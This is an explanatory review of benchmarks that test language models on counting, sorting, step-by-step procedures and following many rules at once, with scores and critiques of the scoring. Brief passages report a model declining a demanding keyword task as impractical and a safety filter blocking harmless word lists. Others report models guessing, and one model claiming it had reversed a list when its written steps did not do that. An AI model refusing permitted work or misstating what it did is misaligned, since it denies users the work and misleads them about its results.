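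The cause of these gaps is harder to identify. A chemical name averages about 41 tokens and a symbol about 3, so lists with the same number of items differ greatly in length. Ríos-García and colleagues also tested lists with about the same number of tokens, and every model still had a gap of more than 25 points. But a list of symbols then has to contain roughly ten times as many items as a list of chemicals, so the lists differ in item count instead. Models did surprisingly poorly on symbols and well on the longer phone numbers, which is better evidence against a simple length effect.

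The gap may not come from the items' meaning either. Shuffling the tokens inside each item, which destroys most of its meaning, changed the models' accuracy, but once the prompt also named the separator, the results were about the same as for intact items. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest in their appendix that the models respond to the distribution of tokens rather than to their meaning.

More than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of 10, so the bias toward round numbers that McCoy and colleagues found also appears in newer models. When the models could run Python code as agents, accuracy rose, but the gap between kinds of items also widened. Python's count can't depend on whether the items are cities or chemicals, so the remaining errors must come from another step, perhaps copying the list into the code.

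### Swapping words between sets

Akhbari and colleagues' set tasks control the content more tightly. The model gets two sets of 2 to 16 items and has to find, for example, their union (everything in either set) or their intersection (everything in both). In one experiment, each set started with words from a single category, such as mammals in the first and vehicles in the second. The researchers then swapped half of the words between the sets. The words and set sizes stay the same, so neither item length nor rare vocabulary can explain a difference in performance.

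Claude 3 Haiku, the only model in this experiment, averaged 91.8% before the exchange, 71.9% after it, and 81.1% on random sets of words. Most of the drop came from two of the four operations. Accuracy on intersections fell from 91.1% to 50.1%, while accuracy on unions fell only from 91.6% to 88.6%.

The pattern suggests that the errors come from matching words by meaning. One pair of exchanged sets has "grandpa" in the first and "gramps" in the second. The sets share no word, so their intersection is empty, but a model that matches by meaning may include one or both. The union requires matching between the sets only to remove duplicates. Number words could cause a similar conflict in sorting, since alphabetical order puts "eight" before "two". The prompts asked Haiku to reason step by step, so the errors weren't just a result of answering too quickly. Haiku is a small model from 2024, though,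 and larger ones might do better.

### Does a model that is sensitive to content have a procedure?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models only approximate algorithms. This is right for o3 and Claude if an algorithm must ignore what it is counting, because a procedure that treated all items alike from start to finish could not perform so differently on lists of the same length.

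But a model may still have a counting procedure, because counting a list involves at least two stages. The model has to recognise where each item begins and ends, and then add up the items. The second stage could work the same way whatever the items are, even if the first doesn't. Similarly, a person counting long chemical names is more likely to lose their place than one counting cities.

Ríos-García and colleagues tried to separate recognising items from adding them up by asking models to copy the list with a tag around each item. Most models did this more reliably than they counted, which suggests that their difficulty is in adding. However, copying a list lets a model deal with one item at a time as it writes, unlike giving a count straight away. But o3, which had the largest gap, did not tag items more reliably than it counted them, so difficulty in recognising items could still explain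 the most important case.

Wrong answers can be more informative than scores here, because exact match gives zero to both a nearly correct answer and an unrelated one. When GPT-4 wrote "changed" for "chanted", it must have decoded nearly all of the message, because it could not have guessed the rest of the sentence. It seems to have used a working procedure with a bias towards likely text. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 once answered with a famous line from *Hamlet* that had nothing to do with the message and showed no sign of decoding.

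Claude 3 was in between. It decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests a method that isn't limited to the common ones, but its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13.

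## Following a written procedure step by step

When a model decodes a cipher wrongly, it may have chosen a bad method or made a mistake applying a good one. Evaluators can separate planning (deciding which steps to take) from execution (carrying them out) by writing the method into the prompt. Fujisawa and colleagues did this in ProcBench, which has 23 tasks, each with a fixed description of the procedure. The model might have to rotate part of a string, move an "x" along a row of dashes, or replace numbers in a sentence with words from a list. For each task, a generator produced ten problems at each length from 2 to 25 steps, or 240 problems per task and 5,520 in total.

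ProcBench requires the model to report the state after every step as well as the final result. This shows the evaluator where an answer first went wrong, and it helps the model as a chain of thought does. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), models that failed completely when one message contained two actions did much better when they could write down the state after the first action. ProcBench therefore tests execution under fairly favourable conditions if the model writes the steps before the result. Its templates ask for the final string "along with" the intermediate ones, so a model may put the final string first and lose some of this help.

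### Scoring an answer state by state

In the DeleteChar task, the model gets a string and a list of letters and deletes the letters one at a time. In one problem, the string is "hchouumkd" and the letters are c, u, h, k, d, o, h, m. The correct strings after each deletion are "hhouumkd", "hhoumkd", "houmkd", "houmd", "houm", "hum", "um" and "u".

Fujisawa and colleagues define four measures:

- Prefix match length is the number of states the model gets right before its first error.
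- Prefix accuracy is the prefix match length divided by the number of states in the correct answer or in the model's answer, whichever is larger.
- Sequential match is 1 if the model's whole sequence of states is identical to the correct one, and 0 otherwise.
- Final match is 1 if the last state is right, whatever came before it.

If the first error comes at step 4 of 8, the prefix match length is 3, the prefix accuracy is 3/8 (0.375) and the sequential match is 0. The final match depends on what the error was.

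| Answer | Prefix match length | Prefix accuracy | Sequential match | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight states correct | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes d at step 4 and k at step 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
| Deletes u as well as k at step 4, and ends with an empty string | 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight states correct, but lists the starting string first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model that deletes d too early has only one wrong state, "houmk", and is correct again from step 5. It gets the same prefix accuracy as the model that never recovers, because the measure counts only the steps before the first error. The answer in the last row contains no wrong deletions, but it lists the starting string, which the template forbids. This moves every state along by one place, so none of them matches. A prefix accuracy of 0 can therefore result from complete failure at the task or from a single formatting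 mistake.

### The 2024 results

The table gives the average sequential match for the seven models that Fujisawa and colleagues tested, and the prefix accuracy on long problems.

| Model | Short (2–6 steps) | Medium (7–16) | Long (17–25) | Prefix accuracy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.656 | 0.563 | 0.333 | 0.599 |
| o1-mini | 0.722 | 0.484 | 0.214 | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | 0.396 | 0.285 | 0.204 | 0.344 |
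| Mistral Large | 0.366 | 0.239 | 0.142 | 0.265 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.455 | 0.221 | 0.115 | 0.255 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.167 | 0.117 | 0.071 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.143 |

These models are far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of errors is still informative. o1-mini and GPT-4o completed almost the same share of long problems without error, but o1-mini usually got much further before its first mistake. Scoring only complete answers would not have shown this difference.

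The scores fell with length, but less steeply than they would have if the only problem were small slips, equally likely for a given model at every step, whatever the task or the length of the problem. Short problems have 4 steps on average and long ones 21. GPT-4o's score on short problems would then imply about 1% on long ones, and o1-preview's about 11%. On the long problems, GPT-4o scored 20% and o1-preview scored 33%.

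Models must therefore have failed many of the short problems for some other reason. One is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Some models did well at every length on FindCyclic, which involves moving around a circle of letters, while many did badly on sorting and filling in words even when the problems were short. Another is that some answers were wrong from the first state. The share of o1-preview's answers with an error there was nearly the same at every length, which suggests misread instructions or formatting mistakes more than a model losing its place.

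Later researchers have mostly built their own tests of this kind instead of rerunning ProcBench. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) gave 20 models short synthetic programs and asked for an exact record of each program's execution, step by step. Even the newest reasoning models at the time had trouble staying correct throughout. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) used written arithmetic procedures and found that accuracy fell as the procedures became longer and as steps referred back to earlier results. It didn't test commercial frontier models, so it gives little indication of how the best current models would do on ProcBench.

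### A language model between the answer and the score

Models answered ProcBench's questions in free text, and GPT-4o then converted every reply into a structured format that a program could compare with the correct states. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect this conversion as well as the models' accuracy.

The conversion could change scores in either direction. GPT-4o might remove a starting string that the template forbids, which would turn a prefix accuracy of 0 into a perfect score. It might also miscopy or omit a state. A reply to a 25-step problem contains 25 strings to copy, so copying errors would lower scores most on long problems, which would look like a decline in the tested model's performance.

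The scores put only a loose limit on how much damage the conversion could have done. At least 72% of o1-mini's short answers survived it intact, because that share matched exactly. For long answers the best score is o1-preview's 33%, so the conversion could in principle have spoiled many correct answers. Damage on that scale is unlikely, because copying strings is much easier than carrying out the procedures.

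Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large also tended to return more states than the problem had steps. Any extra state sets the sequential match to 0, even if the model carried out every step correctly. Some of Gemini's low scores may therefore come from how it laid out its answers.

### When the instruction is incomplete

ProcBench is supposed to give the model everything it needs, but its sorting template doesn't specify whether each search for a letter continues from where the last one stopped or starts again at the left. The procedure starts with the letter a and the first position in the string. At each step, the model searches for the letter from left to right, swaps it with the character at the current position, and moves to the next position. It repeats this "until the whole string has been searched" and then moves to the next letter.

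The difference matters even for a string as short as "baa". Under both readings, the procedure first finds the a in the middle and swaps it with the b, giving "aba", and then moves to the second position. A continued search next finds the a at the end and swaps it with the b, giving "aab". A restarted search finds the a now at the front and swaps it with the b, which undoes the first swap and gives "baa" again.

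The correct answers that Fujisawa and colleagues published with the problems use the continued search. For "heuaax", the states are "aeuhax", "aauhex" and "aaehux". A restarted search would give "eauhax" as the second state.

Most human readers would probably choose the continued search, because a restarted one can't even sort "ba". To make that choice, they have to know what sorting is and check whether the procedure achieves it, but ProcBench was meant to measure execution without that kind of reasoning. A model that took "at each step, search from left to right" literally would restart the search and lose points for following the instruction as written.

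Sorting was one of the hardest tasks for the 2024 models, perhaps partly because of the gap in the template. The scores don't show how much the gap contributed, because a model can fail at sorting by swaps in many other ways. For example, it could ignore the procedure and sort the string its own way, getting the final string right but the intermediate ones wrong.

Fujisawa and colleagues looked for signs of flawed problems. Only 91 of the 5,520 problems had a prefix accuracy of 0 for every model, which they take as evidence that few problems are contradictory or unsolvable. But this check would usually miss the ambiguity in the sorting template. The two readings agree on the first swap unless the string already begins with its alphabetically earliest letter, so a model that restarts its search still gets some credit.

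DeleteChar has a similar gap, since its template doesn't specify which copy of a repeated letter to delete. The choice makes no difference for "hchouumkd" with the letters in the given order, because the two h's are next to each other by the time the model has to delete one. If h had come first on the list, "chouumkd" and "hcouumkd" would both have been reasonable answers. An evaluator could find gaps like these by asking two people to each write a program from the instruction alone and comparing the outputs.

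### Many rules in force at once

A 25-step ProcBench problem repeats one short procedure, and at each step the model needs only the current state and the next item. Many practical prompts are demanding because they instead contain dozens or hundreds of rules that all apply to the same answer, and most of those rules don't depend on the result of an earlier step.

The number of rules is an imperfect measure of this kind of difficulty, because some rules are harder to follow than others. In Harada and colleagues' writing tasks, GPT-4o included a title every time when that was the only requirement, but hit a specified character count only 62% of the time. Rules can also make each other harder to follow. Kutomanov points to an example from the same study's programming tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code to 79 characters in 97% of cases when this was the only style rule, but in 2% when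 five others applied as well. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the figures were 99% and 20%. The other rules included adding a licence notice and a requirement on the length of variable names, which may have made the lines longer, so the drop doesn't show that the models could no longer keep track of six rules.

Kutomanov's word-replacement test avoids this problem. The prompt contains a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. If the rules are "lamp becomes river" and "stone becomes cloud", then "stone lamp door" becomes "cloud river door". The rules can't interfere with each other, because each applies only to its own word. Every word is a single token, so the model doesn't have to deal with spelling.

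Each occurrence of a word that needs replacing is a separate trial, scored as correct or incorrect, and the program records the word's position in the text and its rule's position in the list. Kutomanov can therefore estimate separately how accuracy depends on the number of rules, the length of the text, the share of words to replace and a rule's position in the list. The main result is the instruction capacity, the number of rules at which the model still makes a given share of replacements correctly.

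GPT-4o mini made 642,430 replacements in 2,958 requests. It could follow about 37 rules while getting 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Reporting how many rules a model can follow therefore also requires describing the text.

The 95% threshold is also much more lenient than exact match. If each of 37 rules applied once, with 95% accuracy and independent errors, only about 15% of the texts would be free of errors (0.95 to the power of 37). But the errors in one text are probably related. Some of GPT-4o mini's answers collapsed partway through, and Kutomanov models these collapses separately.

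Kutomanov measured only GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. The figure of 37 is weak evidence about current models, so the study's main contribution is its method.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) reports a less controlled test of many more models. In its benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words. A program checks for each exact word, and the score is the share of words included. When given 500 words, the best of the 20 models included 68% of them.

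According to Kutomanov's summary, accuracy declined in three ways. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to some number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost accuracy early. Most errors on long lists were omissions. At 150 to 200 words, models were noticeably more likely to omit words from the last third of the list than from the first, but on the longest lists the errors were spread evenly.

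These shapes may depend partly on how one fits the curves. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalysed 5,993 of the IFScale reports and found that a straight line fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro's results better than the other curves it compared. The reanalysis also shows that the 24 model configurations scored between 6.7% and 68.9% when given 500 words to include.

Keywords are more uniform than the requirements in Harada and colleagues' tasks, but they still interact, because the report has to be coherent. A plain list of the 500 words would satisfy every instruction, but IFScale rejects such lists. It also uses a judge model to reject incoherent reports, so the scores cover only answers that passed. Fitting "logistics" into a business report is easier than fitting in a word from an unrelated field, and each added word makes the report harder to write, which explains some of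 the decline.

Newer models have surpassed the original results. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI applications, reran the test in May 2026 and described the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first retested three of the original models and got similar curves, with differences of up to about 10 points at 500 words. Newer models scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize switched to a vocabulary of 10,000 words and tried much longer lists.

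| Model | Result on longer lists |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 99% of words up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000, then often produced little or no report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half of the words at 5,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to omit words at about 750 and omitted nearly half at 2,000 |

Some of the failures on the longest lists had little to do with losing track of instructions. Gemini used up its output allowance on its chain of thought. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped and replied that a coherent report with so many required words was impractical. Requests to Claude often triggered a safety filter, apparently because long lists of random words contained combinations that looked dangerous, and Arize had to remove words until most requests went through. The GPT-5.5 results come from only 92 calls, including trial runs, so its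 99% is less certain than the original scores, though the improvement at 500 words is too large for this to matter much.

Results from another recent test look much worse, but they count only answers that break no rules at all. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave models between 10 and 160 rules in different formats, either in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) or in the message itself. Kutomanov's review of what appears to be the same experiment reports that by 80 rules, almost every answer from all five models broke at least one, whatever the format. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect answer less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5's 99% on 5,000 words would also count as a failure under this scoring, because about 50 words are missing.

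The number of rules that apply to the same text also seems to matter more than the total number of rules. *LIFT* (2026) used documents in which each section has its own constraints. Constraints in other sections had almost no effect on Kimi K3. They lowered GPT-5.5's performance by about 1.5% for each step up in their number, compared with 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. But this robustness didn't help the frontier models on tasks where all the constraints applied to the same text. This pattern fits GPT-5.5's high scores on keywords, since a model can put each keyword in a different sentence.

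### When the rules are a grammar

Word replacements can be done in any order, and ProcBench gives the order of its steps. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model rules that depend on one another, and the model has to work out which ones to use and when. The rules form a context-free grammar, a set of instructions for building strings by replacing one symbol at a time. The model has to decide whether the grammar can produce a given string.

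A small grammar might have these rules:

- S becomes A B
- A becomes C A, or q
- B becomes r
- C becomes p

Starting from S, the rules can produce "ppqr". S becomes A B, A becomes C A twice, and the remaining symbols become p, p, q and r. The rules can't produce "pqpr", because A always yields some number of p's followed by a single q. To establish this, the model has to rule out every possible derivation rather than follow a single one.

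The task is fully specified because the grammar determines the answer, but it tests planning as well as execution. An earlier version of *RELIC* presented it as a test of "compositional instruction following", and the later version presents it as a test of complex reasoning. The second description fits better, because a model could apply every rule correctly and still fail to find the right combination.

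Petty and colleagues generated 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules that split one symbol into two, and tested eight models on strings of up to 50 symbols. They ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025. The scores give equal weight to strings that the grammar can produce and strings that it can't, so guessing gets 50%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
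| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Three small open models | 47.9% to 48.8% |

GPT-4.1 did worse than its smaller version partly because it answered "no" to most strings. Some models were accurate on small grammars and short strings, but all of them scored at or below chance when the number of splitting rules approached 500. Accuracy also fell quickly once strings exceeded about 5 to 15 symbols.

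Some decline is unavoidable. The time that standard methods need grows with the number of rules and with the cube of the string's length. For 500 rules and a string of 50 symbols, this comes to about 62 million basic steps, far more than a model could write out. But the models' chains of thought peaked at only about 10% of the maximum allowed length, then shrank as the strings got longer.

Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the chains of thought of the three GPT-4.1 models to find out what the models were doing instead. On very short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer strings, they increasingly guessed from superficial features, such as the string's length. OpenAI hides the full chains of o3 and o4-mini, so the only evidence that those models guessed is that their chains also became shorter.

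Guessing is hard to detect from the answers alone, because the model only has to reply "yes" or "no". One model correctly rejected a string but gave an invalid reason, that the string lacked a symbol which wasn't in the grammar at all. If the task had required a full derivation for every "yes", a program could have checked those answers step by step, as in ProcBench. A "no" would still be hard to check, because there is no derivation to show.

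Two features of the test could inflate the scores. The strings that the grammars couldn't produce were random sequences of symbols, which are easier to reject than strings that are almost valid. Petty and colleagues' generator can also make invalid strings by slightly changing valid ones, and they recommend this harder version for more capable models. They also point out that models may have learned standard methods for the problem in training, even though the grammars are new.

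## Sorting and duplicating lists

A badly sorted list often reveals more about the cause of an error than a wrong yes-or-no answer does. Items may be out of order, missing or added, or the model may have surrounded the list with an explanation that a program can't read. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) scores these faults separately.

Unlike ProcBench's sorting task, which specifies every swap, SortBench lets the model use any sorting method. The prompt instructs the model to follow the default order in the Python programming language for the type of data in the list, keep the format, and output nothing else. Python sorts numbers by size and text alphabetically, with capitals before lowercase letters. The task is therefore fully specified only if the model has learned this convention.

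Herbold generated 18 kinds of list. The three basic kinds are whole numbers up to 1,000, decimals in the same range, and English words. The nine harder kinds include very large numbers, decimals between 0 and 0.0001, negative numbers, random five-letter strings, English words with the same three letters added to the front ("rrrapple"), and number words such as "seven". The other six are controls made from the basic kinds. Each kind has ten lists at each of eight lengths, doubling from 2 items to 256, which makes 1,440 lists. Herbold gave them to seven models from 2024 and early 2025.

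### Separate scores for format, order and faithfulness

The order score combines two error rates, the share of all pairs of items in the wrong order and the share of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. One item far from its proper place puts many pairs in the wrong order, but only one or two neighbouring pairs.

Order = 1 − (share of pairs out of order + share of neighbours out of order) / 2

This score is computed from the model's answer alone, so any sorted list gets full marks, even one with the wrong items. A second score measures faithfulness to the input, meaning whether the answer contains exactly the items in the original list. It counts added and missing items, each as a share of the original list's length.

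Faithfulness = 1 − (share added + share missing) / 2

Total = format × (order + faithfulness) / 2

The format score is 1 for a valid Python list and 0.75 for one with small faults, such as a missing closing bracket. It is 0.5 if Herbold needed special code to extract the list, and 0 if there was no usable list.

The table shows how these formulas score four validly formatted answers to the list [3, 1, 2].

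| Answer | Order | Faithfulness | Total | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [1, 3] | 1 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0 |
| [3, 1, 2] | 0.417 | 1 | 0.708 | 0 |
| [4, 5, 6] | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The answer [1, 3] omits a third of the list and still scores 0.917. Errors lower the score even less on longer lists. A model that dropped one item from every list of 256 would score 0.999 on them without sorting any correctly.

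Wrong answers can also score highly. In a long shuffled list, about half of all pairs and half of neighbouring pairs are out of order, so returning the list unchanged scores about 0.75. Llama 3.1 scored 0.727 on the basic lists, although its order score there was 0.989. A model that can sort but loses items and breaks the format may therefore score lower than one that doesn't sort at all.

### Results and controls

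Herbold weights each list length by its number of items, so the 256-item lists account for half of a model's final score. The order, faithfulness and format columns below cover all 18 kinds of list.

| Model | Total | Order | Faithfulness | Format | Total, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.963 |
| GPT-4o | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.969 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.842 | 0.919 | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.796 |
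| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.819 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.795 | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.704 | 0.915 | 0.716 | 0.843 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.524 | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.638 | 0.345 |

The totals include the six controls, which were easy for the best models. On the other twelve kinds of list, o3-mini averaged 0.968 and GPT-4o 0.872, a wider gap than in the totals.

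All seven models did fairly well on short lists. o3-mini scored 1.000 at every length up to 16, getting all 720 lists exactly right. The weaker scores on short lists seem to come mostly from format. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.867 on lists of two items, and it often added an explanation after the list.

On long lists, models dropped items and added new ones. o3-mini's faithfulness fell on long lists of random strings, prefixed words and tiny decimals, all of which take many tokens per item. Llama often dropped the minus sign from negative numbers, which counts as one missing item and one added item.

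To sort a list, a model must work out the order and write out every item. The control lists help to test these two steps separately. Half of them were already sorted, so the model only had to repeat them. In the other half, every item appeared twice, which tested whether the model kept both copies. The control lists used the same kinds of items as the basic lists, so their faithfulness scores can be compared with those for the basic lists.

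| Model | Faithfulness, basic lists | Faithfulness, controls |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.970 | 0.991 |
| GPT-4o | 0.955 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.904 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.709 | 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.694 | 0.756 |

GPT-4o almost never lost items in the controls, so its losses on the basic lists came from having to sort while writing. It handled even the doubled lists almost perfectly, perhaps because a doubled list of 256 items has only 128 different ones to sort.

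The two Claude models lost about as many items on the controls as on the basic lists, so sorting wasn't their main problem. A limit on the length of their replies might explain the losses, since a reply that stops too early would lack both items and the closing bracket. Each model left the closing bracket off about 200 lists, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost items from lists of words and decimals but not from lists of whole numbers, which take fewer tokens. Herbold doesn't mention such a limit and attributes the lost items to the models.

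DeepSeek-R1's errors had a different source. Its chains of thought sometimes compared words letter by letter, looked for an equation behind a list of numbers, or wrote the whole list out again and again, with a risk of losing items each time. The replies that Herbold couldn't read at all had by far the longest chains. Herbold concludes that long reasoning distracted the model from the instruction. Some of the chains may instead have been long because the model was already struggling.

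### Number words turned into numbers

When sorting lists of number words, o3-mini often converted the words to integers and sorted those, so its order score stayed high while its faithfulness fell. A model that does this returns [1, 2, 8] for ["two", "eight", "one"] instead of ["eight", "one", "two"].

The prompt asked for Python's usual order, and the quotation marks identify the items as text, though it may have been misunderstood, since someone asked to sort these words might well sort them by value. o3-mini could also apply Python's order to such words, because the 720 short lists it got right included 40 lists of number words. When Herbold gave o3-mini a list of 256 number words twice through the ChatGPT website, it sorted them alphabetically once and converted them the other time. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that the items were strings to be sorted alphabetically,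 and then sorted them by value anyway.

This is therefore mainly a failure to obey the instruction. The models could identify the right rule but didn't always keep to it, so the original words were lost, which is a different error from losing track of a few items in a long list. A clearer prompt might still have prevented some of the errors, since Herbold used only one wording, which never includes the word "alphabetically".

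Separate scores for order and faithfulness can mislead here. A model that sorted by value but kept the words would return ["one", "two", "eight"], with an order score of 0.417 and perfect faithfulness. A model that returned [1, 2, 8] would get a perfect order score and zero for faithfulness. Both models would have wrongly sorted by value, but the first would appear bad at sorting and the second bad at copying.

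Herbold reports that models without a chain of thought didn't convert the words. A model that writes out intermediate steps has more opportunity to restate the task, and may change it in doing so. GPT-4o kept the words but didn't reliably put the longer lists in order.

### Nearly perfect order, no correct lists

Herbold doesn't report how many lists each model got exactly right. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) reports both kinds of score for GPT-4.1 on sorting historical events by date. The prompt doesn't include the dates, so the task isn't fully specified, but Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman used only events that the model had dated correctly when asked about each separately.

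| Events in the list | Rank correlation | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order is perfect, and 0 means it is unrelated to the right one. Between 5 and 20 events, this measure hardly changes, while the share of lists sorted entirely correctly falls from 45% to zero. Each row is based on only 20 lists, but the difference is too large to be chance. Partial credit is useful for comparing models that all make mistakes, but exact match is the better guide for someone who needs a correctly sorted list.

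The same researchers also had GPT-4.1 sort random selections of US presidents. With 25 or 30 names, it left out at least one in more than half of the trials. With 40, it added presidents who weren't on the list in 85% of trials. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman removed missing and added names before calculating the correlations, so those scores don't measure whether the model kept to the names it was given.

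The longest list contained 43 presidents. The researchers had left out only Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, because their terms were not consecutive. GPT-4.1 put the 43 in almost perfect order, but in 95% of trials it added at least one president, who must have been Cleveland or Trump. It seems to have recited the familiar full sequence instead of sorting the list it was given.

Reasoning removed these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (a setting that gives it a long chain of thought) sorted every list of presidents perfectly, and so did GPT-5 at medium and high reasoning effort. When Claude ran without extended thinking, or GPT-5 ran at minimal effort, exact match again fell quickly as the lists grew. In the one chain of thought that Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman print, Claude first wrote down the presidents' terms of office and marked those who were "not on the list",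 so it was checking which names belonged in the answer as well as sorting them.

### Writing the steps into the prompt

A prompt can also prescribe what the model writes before it answers. In *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared four prompts on nine small tasks: a bare request, a request to think step by step, a set of well-chosen steps, and a set of steps they considered correct but poorly chosen. The table shows the percentage of problems GPT-4o mini answered correctly, out of 1,000 for each figure.

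| Task | Letters | Bare request | Free chain of thought | Well-chosen steps | Poorly chosen steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 8 | 33.4 | 28.1 | 39.8 | 29.4 |
| Sorting | 10 | 24.2 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 20.4 |
| Sorting | 12 | 18.9 | 9.0 | 24.2 | 13.7 |
| Sorting | 15 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| Duplicating | 40 | 62.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 66.3 |
| Duplicating | 50 | 61.0 | 68.6 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| Duplicating | 60 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 65.7 |
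| Duplicating | 70 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 59.6 |

For sorting, even the bare request specifies insertion sort. The well-chosen steps are to take the letters one at a time, insert each into its place in a new list, and write out that list after every insertion. For duplicating a string of two different letters, the well-chosen steps are only to copy the string and append the copy to the original.

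Unguided step-by-step reasoning made sorting worse at every length, while the well-chosen steps improved it by 4 to 6 points over the bare request. For duplicating, unguided reasoning did almost as well as the well-chosen steps. Chance alone can produce differences of up to about 4 points between two of these figures, so the steps may have added nothing over unguided reasoning on this task. This is plausible, because "copy the string and append the copy" adds little information to the word "duplicate".

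Duplicating also got hardly any harder as the strings grew. With the bare request, accuracy was 62.7% at 40 letters and 62.4% at 70. If every letter carried the same small risk of error, it would have fallen to about 44%, so most of the failures must have had a cause other than occasional slips, perhaps something about particular strings. Sorting accuracy fell from 33.4% at 8 letters to 8.1% at 15, somewhat faster than a constant risk per letter would predict.

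### What to write down at each step

The choice of steps matters because a model's later passes can build only on the text its earlier passes produced. Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt as selecting which part of the model's internal information goes into that text. Their clearest example is the task of deciding whether a letter appears an even number of times in a list.

The well-chosen steps have the model write a running count after each letter. Each number depends only on the previous number and the next letter, so no step is hard. The poorly chosen steps have the model write "yes" or "no" after each letter, depending on whether it is the one to be counted. This procedure is also correct, but it produces a list as long as the original, and the model still has to count the yeses at the end. With 20 letters, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o mini was right 95.3% of the time with the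 running count, 88.1% with the free chain of thought, 57.9% with the bare request and 49.9% with the yes-or-no answers.

In insertion sort, it is useful to write out the part of the list already in order. For the letters d, b, c, a, the model writes "d", "bd", "bcd" and "abcd". At each step it only has to place one new letter, but it also has to copy everything it has sorted so far. Sorting 15 letters this way means writing 120, and sorting 256 items means writing 32,896. The model can lose an item each time it copies the list, which may be why GPT-4o mini still scored 12.9% on 15 letters with these well-chosen steps.

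Models can lose items even after finishing the difficult part of a task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model correctly reversed a list of 15 letters, but when it joined them into a string, it returned only 13.

Some of the poorly chosen steps are wrong, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The sorting loop runs one step too far, to a position past the end of the list. The steps for reversing a list move the leftmost letter to the right-hand end, once for each letter. Applied to "abcd", this gives "bcda", "cdab", "dabc" and finally "abcd", so the list ends up unchanged.

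With these steps, GPT-4o mini still reversed 30.9% of ten-letter lists correctly. Following the procedure would have given the wrong answer for any list that doesn't read the same in both directions, so the model must have departed from it to reach the stated goal. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the model wrote out all 15 moves, wrote that the list was now reversed, and then gave the reversed list, which didn't follow from the moves. It then dropped a letter while joining the list into a string, so its final answer was wrong. Without that error, exact match would have counted the answer as correct because it checks only the final string, but the answer would still have failed a test of whether the model followed the steps.

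### Textbook algorithms in plain language

A year earlier, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had tested much more detailed instructions in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They took 26 algorithms from a standard textbook, including four for sorting, and wrote each one out as numbered steps in plain language. GPT-4 solved all ten random problems for every algorithm, but averaged 65.4% when the prompt gave the algorithm as Python code instead.

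Their prompts tightly controlled what the model wrote. The model had to print the current values before using them and compare two values before stating the result, because a model that begins with "yes, they match" has to decide in a single pass, before it has written the values side by side. The prompts labeled each list item with its position so that the model didn't have to count to find it. They also included the first step of the calculation and told the model not to skip any steps.

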